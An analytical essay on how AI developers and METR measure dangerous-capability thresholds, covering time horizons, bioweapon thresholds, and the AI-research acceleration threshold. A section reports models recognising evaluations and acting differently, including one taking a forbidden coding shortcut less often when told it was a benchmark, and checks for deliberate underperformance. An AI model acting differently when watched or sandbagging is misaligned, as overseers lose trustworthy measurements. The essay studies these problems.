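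A model that fails 100 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A 3% success rate is close to useless for most products but could matter a great deal for a catastrophic weapon.

### When a low score is convenient

Crossing a safety threshold costs a developer money, because the developer may have to delay a launch, block some requests or restrict who can use the model. So the worry is that scores on these measurements are too low, whereas people usually suspect benchmark scores of being too high.

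Test scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. A model that refuses a question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. This version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, but the company believes this made no significant difference. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, suggests that poor elicitation may have affected one of the automated tests.

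Selective reporting can also make a model look less capable than it is. If there are five equally reasonable ways to run a test, each with an independent standard error of four points, a developer that reports the lowest result will understate the model's ability by nearly five points on average. Contamination has the opposite effect. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is, so the error at least leads to more caution.

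The wording of a threshold can also favour the convenient answer. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 essay, points out that with only one final line, any missing evidence counts towards "not crossed". It proposes warning levels below the line, with triggers that developers commit to in advance. Partial evidence would then lead to more precautions unless the developer could justify doing without them. Developers would still have to use judgement, but they would have less room to choose an interpretation after seeing the results.

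The substitutes compare as follows:

| Substitute | Does it give a level? | Can it rule out an ability? | What could make the result too low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | No, only gaps between models | No, since few visitors test dangerous expert work | Voters aren't trying to get the model's best performance |
| Secret questions | Yes, for the work they cover | Yes, while capable models pass and others fail | Refusals or weak elicitation |
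| Expert judgement | Yes, in words | Sometimes, if the experts try hard enough | A poor choice of experts, or too little time |
| Composite indices | Only relative to other models and tests | No, since a general score can hide a specialised skill | Missing or badly run tests |

Secret questions and expert judgement are the best measurements for safety thresholds. Votes are almost irrelevant, and an index is more useful for noticing that models are improving unusually fast than for showing what a particular model can't do.

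### METR's time horizon

With its time horizon, METR tried to express AI ability in units that mean something outside a benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's speed, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

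To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to finish the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

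The horizon is an average over tasks that vary a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also uses times from people who start each task without background knowledge, so someone who already knew the project would finish a two-hour task faster.

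Equal multiples of task time also do not mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

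By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was far too low.

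In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is more than six times the bottom. Models would have needed about a year and a half to improve that much at the average pace of 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. METR also warned in the same update that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

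The interval is so wide because models with very different horizons can get similar scores. If β is 1 and a test has 19 tasks that each take a person eight hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve about 13 of them, and one with a 55-hour horizon about 17. Luck alone could easily account for two of those four extra tasks, so the test couldn't reliably show whether a model was above or below a 40-hour threshold.

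Adding longer tasks helps, but it is expensive, and very long tasks may differ in kind from short ones. A month-long project divides fairly well into smaller jobs that different people can do, unlike a one-hour debugging job. Cotra therefore suspects that a model able to do 80-hour tasks reliably might make progress on projects of almost any length, at least with good record-keeping. If so, task length stops being a good guide to ability just when thresholds depend on it.

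In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new results that METR published on 20 November. METR had added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

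Models fail these new tasks, which restores some of what the old ones had lost. But METR's own staff decided whether the evaluations were useful, so this result rests on expert judgement rather than an automatic check. The full title of the November update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Models that recognise a test

A low result can also mislead if the model behaves differently during a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Signs of it sometimes appear in the model's reasoning, and sometimes researchers can find them only by examining its internal workings. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that remarks about being tested appeared in the reasoning of Meta's model Muse Spark at the highest rate Apollo Research had seen, and that the model named Apollo and METR.

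Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.2 acted differently because it thought it was being tested. It did this in its automated behavioural audit, which puts the model in many simulated situations to see whether it misbehaves. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

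cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Both matter. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 43% of transcripts, the audit will show a rate just under 3%. If suspicion makes the model behave worse, the audit will overstate the problem.

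OpenAI found the second pattern in some tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

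A small outside experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming environment that tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Together with OpenAI's findings, it suggests that evaluators can't assume the effect's direction and correct every score by the same amount.

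Most of this research concerns how models choose to behave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that a safety evaluation usually measures how likely a model is to cause harm, rather than a specific capability. The biology thresholds depend on what a model can do, so the 43% can't be applied to them directly. But a developer that rules out an ability because of a low score also has to believe that the model was trying. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

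### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological risk is harder to observe and measure than the risk of cyberattacks, where experts had a clearer idea of which abilities would be dangerous. Evaluators cannot test the whole path to a biological weapon by letting people try it, so they have to combine evidence from safer tasks.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use existing kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

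Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, and treats its recent models as if they do. That means filtering conversations, limiting who can get exemptions, and protecting the models against theft. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

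For CB-2, the company relies on several kinds of evidence. Experts and non-experts try to plan dangerous projects with the model's help and rate how much it contributed. Other teams use it on difficult but beneficial problems. Automated tests compare its technical skills with those of people or other software.

Experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights that only a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has given any Claude model a 4. The experts also found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, was too optimistic at first and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. These weaknesses are the main reason Anthropic decided that the model did not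 cross CB-2.

In a defensive exercise, five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly better than the three without, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which were which. Five teams are too few to show whether the model can replace specialists. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten.

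In November, Anthropic reported similar evidence for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 thought that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. The graders and participants were also estimating what would have happened without AI, and METR's trial with software developers showed that such estimates can be badly wrong.

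In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross CB-2 but asks what higher number would have led to a different decision. Without an answer, each model can look like a modest improvement on the last while the total change becomes large. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' weaknesses. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 also accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but found that the conclusion depends too heavily on the subjective views of a few experts.

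The threshold also changed this year. Anthropic's August report lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons in its contents. Better definitions may be worth having, but changing them makes it harder to compare results from successive models.

### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps beginners is to give it to some and not others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

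That is reassuring but doesn't rule out much. These shares correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine points in the internet group's favour to six points in the AI group's, so the trial is compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

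A trial like this is more valid than a written exam because it tests what people actually manage to do at the bench. But it is slow, and the models tested were already several months old when the results appeared. Developers have since released much stronger ones. The trial found no significant help from the older models, but that doesn't contradict treating today's models as having crossed CB-1. A larger trial with current models would be the best evidence of whether they have, but a developer would probably have released a newer model before it finished.

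### Who decides when the evidence is unclear

Someone has to decide what to do when tests neither show a dangerous ability nor rule it out. Waiting until the danger is more likely than not would be a poor rule. Suppose stronger safeguards would cost $20 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model had crossed the threshold. They are worth having if the chance that it has crossed is above 2%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, they save it money only if that chance is above 20%. At 10%, the public would want the safeguards and the company would have a financial reason to do without them, so it matters who decides.

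Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can call for deeper study or recommend safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI has sometimes acted before the evidence was conclusive. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in April 2025 the company judged that its models were approaching "high risk" in biology. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its high level, although it had no definitive proof.

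The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, set so that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous, which gives the company some room for error. Google's own governance bodies then judge whether its safety measures are good enough for release.

Anthropic also makes the final decision under its policy, with outside testers contributing evidence. It handles doubt about CB-1 by assuming that its models have crossed the threshold. For CB-2, it decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, but still restricted access to advanced biology research abilities. The formal decision matters less if it doesn't change the extra safeguards.

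The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also leaves the first decision to the developer. But developers that sign it must leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests, including weak elicitation. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can test models itself and restrict or withdraw them.

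California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds, and to follow what they publish. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't set the thresholds, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly interprets ambiguous results as "not crossed" would probably not violate that ban.

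| Framework or law | Who decides first | What it provides for doubtful cases | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Deeper study by an internal group | Its board |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Alerts before the dangerous level | No outside body |
| Anthropic | The company | Case-by-case precautions | No outside body |
| EU code of practice | The developer | A safety margin and usually outside evaluators | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
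| SB 53 | The developer | No specific rule | The attorney general, if the developer breaks the law or its own rules |

All of these arrangements let the developer interpret its own results first. The EU's is the strongest because an outside authority can disagree about the risk and act on it, while California can mainly punish a company for not following its own rules. Embedded evaluators can disagree in public, but they can't overrule anyone.

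A developer and outsiders can read the same evidence differently even when a threshold includes a number. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, while Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company appeared to have already crossed it.

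## How the AI research threshold came to rest on a survey and then an index

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If models help build their successors, new models could arrive so quickly that nobody has time to assess one before the next is in use. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its models had reached the threshold. By the summer it was relying much more on an index of how fast its models' scores were rising.

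### Sixteen employees and one question

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 that February, the model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so good results no longer showed whether it could take over research. Anthropic instead surveyed people who knew the job. Most details of the survey come from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

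The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

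But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from its updated review.

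Following up only with people who gave high answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of 16 employees think a model could replace a researcher and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people then give a high answer, three of them by mistake. The follow-up corrects those three mistakes, but nobody contacts the person who wrongly gave a low answer, so the final count is three instead of four. METR was concerned instead that employees might feel pushed towards a low-risk answer in conversation. It had seen only summaries of the messages, and found no reason in them to think the pressure had been strong.

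The survey's wording leaned the same way. Its title included "ASL 4", the name of one of Anthropic's stricter safety levels, and Anthropic told employees that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor problem, but it considered the missing low-probability answers a significant one.

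METR also thought 16 people were too few. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to 17% of the staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would fix that, but METR doubted the opinions themselves, since the software developers in its first trial had been wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up. It was especially sceptical when people who hadn't used a model much forecast what it could do with better tools.

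### The right answer for other reasons

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if that had been the only evidence it had. It based its agreement on its own evaluations, and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research.

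That was good evidence by the time METR finished its review in late April, but most of it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide. A company can't draw on months of public use when it is deciding whether to release a model, and a model it uses only internally never gets any public use.

METR's more basic objection was to the survey question, because a model can speed up research a great deal without replacing a researcher. AI could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the work. Employees could then honestly say that no model could replace a colleague, even though progress had become much faster. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for automation in other sciences. METR thought that was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

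The survey's one advantage over the saturated tests was that it drew on people who knew which parts of the job the tests left out. But it lacked most of the precision of a test score, outsiders couldn't repeat it, and the people judging the model worked for Anthropic, which sold it. METR recommended letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also suggested tracking quantities that might change before staff opinion did, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and the company's research spending.

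### Outside tests run out

Better outside tests were another option, but those were running out too. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had completed before. METR still believed the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended task, for example, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

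By September, METR was working mostly from Anthropic's own results. For its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on scores Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text. An outside evaluator can still catch faulty reasoning under these conditions, but is much less likely to catch measurement errors.

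### A threshold for speed

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July puts the emphasis on the pace of progress. As Cotra summarises it, a model meets the threshold when two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

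Anthropic wrote about AI doubling the rate of progress before this version, and in April it clarified that language after readers pointed out that it could be clearer. But it still lists an "updated threshold" for automating AI research among the changes since February, so its "no" in February and its later answers don't refer to quite the same threshold.

A threshold for speed addresses METR's objection that research can accelerate without full automation. But a faster pace becomes visible only after models have improved, so a model may have been accelerating research for months before the measurement shows it. The words "or expects" reduce this problem, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a full doubling if it expects one.

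### How the index measures speed

Anthropic measures the pace with AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index, which puts many benchmark results on one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic adds Epoch's public data, but the two sets have few scores in common, so AECI results aren't directly comparable to those on the public index.

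Anthropic plots its models' scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen earlier model. It then divides the later line's slope by the earlier line's. A ratio of 2 would mean that the pace of improvement had doubled.

Here is an invented example. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year, with a standard error of 2, and now rise by 29 points a year, with a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent, the ratio and its error are:

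29 / 15 ≈ 1.9

1.9 × √((2/15)² + (5/29)²) ≈ 0.4

The 95% interval runs from roughly 1.1 to 2.8. Scores are almost certainly rising faster than before, but the chance that the pace has doubled is slightly below 50%. If the error stayed at 0.4, Anthropic would need a measured ratio below about 1.3 to be 95% confident that it hadn't reached the threshold, and one above about 2.7 to be equally confident that it had. For any result in between, the company would have to use its judgement.

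More models would narrow the interval, but they need to be spread over time. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of four points. With six models released at even intervals over a year, the slope has a standard error of about five points a year. If all six come out within six months, the error is nearly ten, and the example's ratio becomes 1.9 ± 0.7. A sudden acceleration is therefore hardest to measure when it has just begun, when a warning would be most useful.

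The result also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may be higher than the average. If scores in the example rose by 15 points a year on average but by 18 during the fastest sustained period, the current pace would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the rate the threshold uses.

A higher ratio also doesn't show what caused the increase. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with an estimated acceleration of 90% beginning in April 2024. Around that time, reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The second part of Anthropic's threshold is essential because a slope can nearly double when people find a better training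 method.

The index improved on the survey because it measured what models could do, and anyone with the scores could check the arithmetic. But outsiders don't have most of the scores, and Anthropic chose the benchmarks. An online analysis of Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two*, raised the possibility that the company also optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. That would distort the measured acceleration if Anthropic were doing this more than before.

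### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, The Next Web reported. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems.

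In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

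METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Anthropic's public sentence was true of its central estimate, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below the threshold.

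In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning, which a company can cross well before a catastrophe becomes likely.

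### What METR found inside

On the same day, METR published a longer study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They didn't try the unreleased models, but they saw their scores.

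These scores matter because Anthropic's staff can use a model long before the public can, or use one the company never releases. METR dated each model by when it became available to most employees. An outsider relying on launch dates would date some of the progress too late and miss some of it.

Several estimates of the acceleration were public by then:

| Estimate | How much faster than before |
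|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

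METR's main figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 mostly because it includes newer unreleased models, according to a summary by Globaia. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. Changing an assumption about task difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

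METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor basis for comparison.

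METR based its overall judgement of "about 2" on the index and on other evidence that readers can't see, and the team wasn't unanimous. The judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to overall capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the acceleration of 2024 may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

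News coverage mostly left out these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. This weakens one explanation of the jump at Mythos Preview, that Anthropic had simply trained a much larger model. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

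It had no decisive evidence for that figure, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

The 80% figure also shows that "a factor of 2" can mean two things. If the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, and AI provides 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would now be 1.2. Models would be improving twice as fast as they used to, but only about 1.7 times as fast as they would without AI. The policy's threshold is a doubling of the old pace with AI as a plausible cause, even if AI alone doesn't double it. Anthropic's public statement in August was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research,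 so it didn't directly address whether the pace had doubled.

In October, AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". A survey like February's might still have ended with a "no". In that sense, METR was right to warn in the spring that research could speed up dramatically before anyone automated it.

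### What the public models show

Mythos Preview had already made it difficult to tell an acceleration from a single jump, because one model is a poor basis for estimating a trend. Benjamin Todd noted that outsiders believed the model was on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's version it seemed to represent about six months of progress in only 2.2 months. That would be 2.7 times the usual pace, much more than the 1.9 times that METR later found over a longer period.

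Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds a one-time gain of 10 points. The index rises by 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount. Someone who fits a line through the year of the jump will see an acceleration, but if nothing else has changed, the next year's gain will be back to 15 points.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), accepts that the public models' scores alone could support this account, with a step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He had always been sceptical of it, and thinks the newer internal models rule it out because their scores continue along the steeper line.

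The internal scores are the strongest evidence of a lasting acceleration, but they are also the hardest for the public to check, because they come from Anthropic and mostly use benchmarks that outsiders can't run. METR noted that those benchmarks were becoming saturated. It also listed overfitting to benchmarks and an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as reasons the acceleration might be smaller than it looked.

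### What a doubling would mean for researchers

Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks a doubling is a much bigger change than it sounds. Her argument gives another way to check the figure.

Cotra treats a model's overall capability as depending on the computing power used to train it and the quality of its algorithms. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one requires three units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

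Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour if the number of experiments stays fixed. Cotra's range of two to three times the pace would therefore require four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster. She concludes that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, though she considers this very uncertain.

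The result depends heavily on how much labour affects the pace. Tripling the pace would take about five times the labour if pace were proportional to labour raised to the power 0.7, and almost 40 times if the power were 0.3.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate in informal emoji polls on Slack in October, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are known to misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Other internal measures are also unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

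Cotra's argument can also count against the claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed. Cotra's model requires at least a fourfold gain for the pace of progress to double, so anyone who still doubts that gain should also doubt the doubling. But Anthropic has since built stronger models, so this doubt may be out of date.

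### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra's view, based on METR's assessment and the wording of the policy, was that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious in its securities filing, where it used the phrase "may imminently meet". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

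Three parts of the policy's wording support Anthropic's caution. METR measured well-specified tasks, and progress on overall capabilities may be slower. METR compared the current pace with that from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not have been Anthropic's fastest sustained period. And with a central estimate of about 2, there is a large chance that the true figure is lower.

The rest of the wording supports Cotra's reading. AI only has to be a plausible cause, and METR thinks it is the main one. Anthropic also doesn't need to have observed a doubling if it expects one. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, although it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the work. If the pace is already close to double and likely to increase, it is hard to see how a company could say it doesn't expect a doubling. Cotra's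 reading therefore seems better, even though the index can't show that the ratio has passed 2.

It matters who chooses between "imminently" and "already", even if the difference may not matter much for safety. In February, Anthropic had said that its Risk Reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model couldn't automate research. If measurements can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, the company is free to decide when those more comprehensive reports are needed.

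### The evidence that readers can't see

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from using confidential details to speed up their own work.

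Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help its competitors do the same, which would make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets, as McCandlish acknowledged when he called the details commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how much each concern contributed to a particular redaction.

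METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which kinds of evidence are missing. They still can't judge whether METR weighed that evidence well, which matters more than usual because much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

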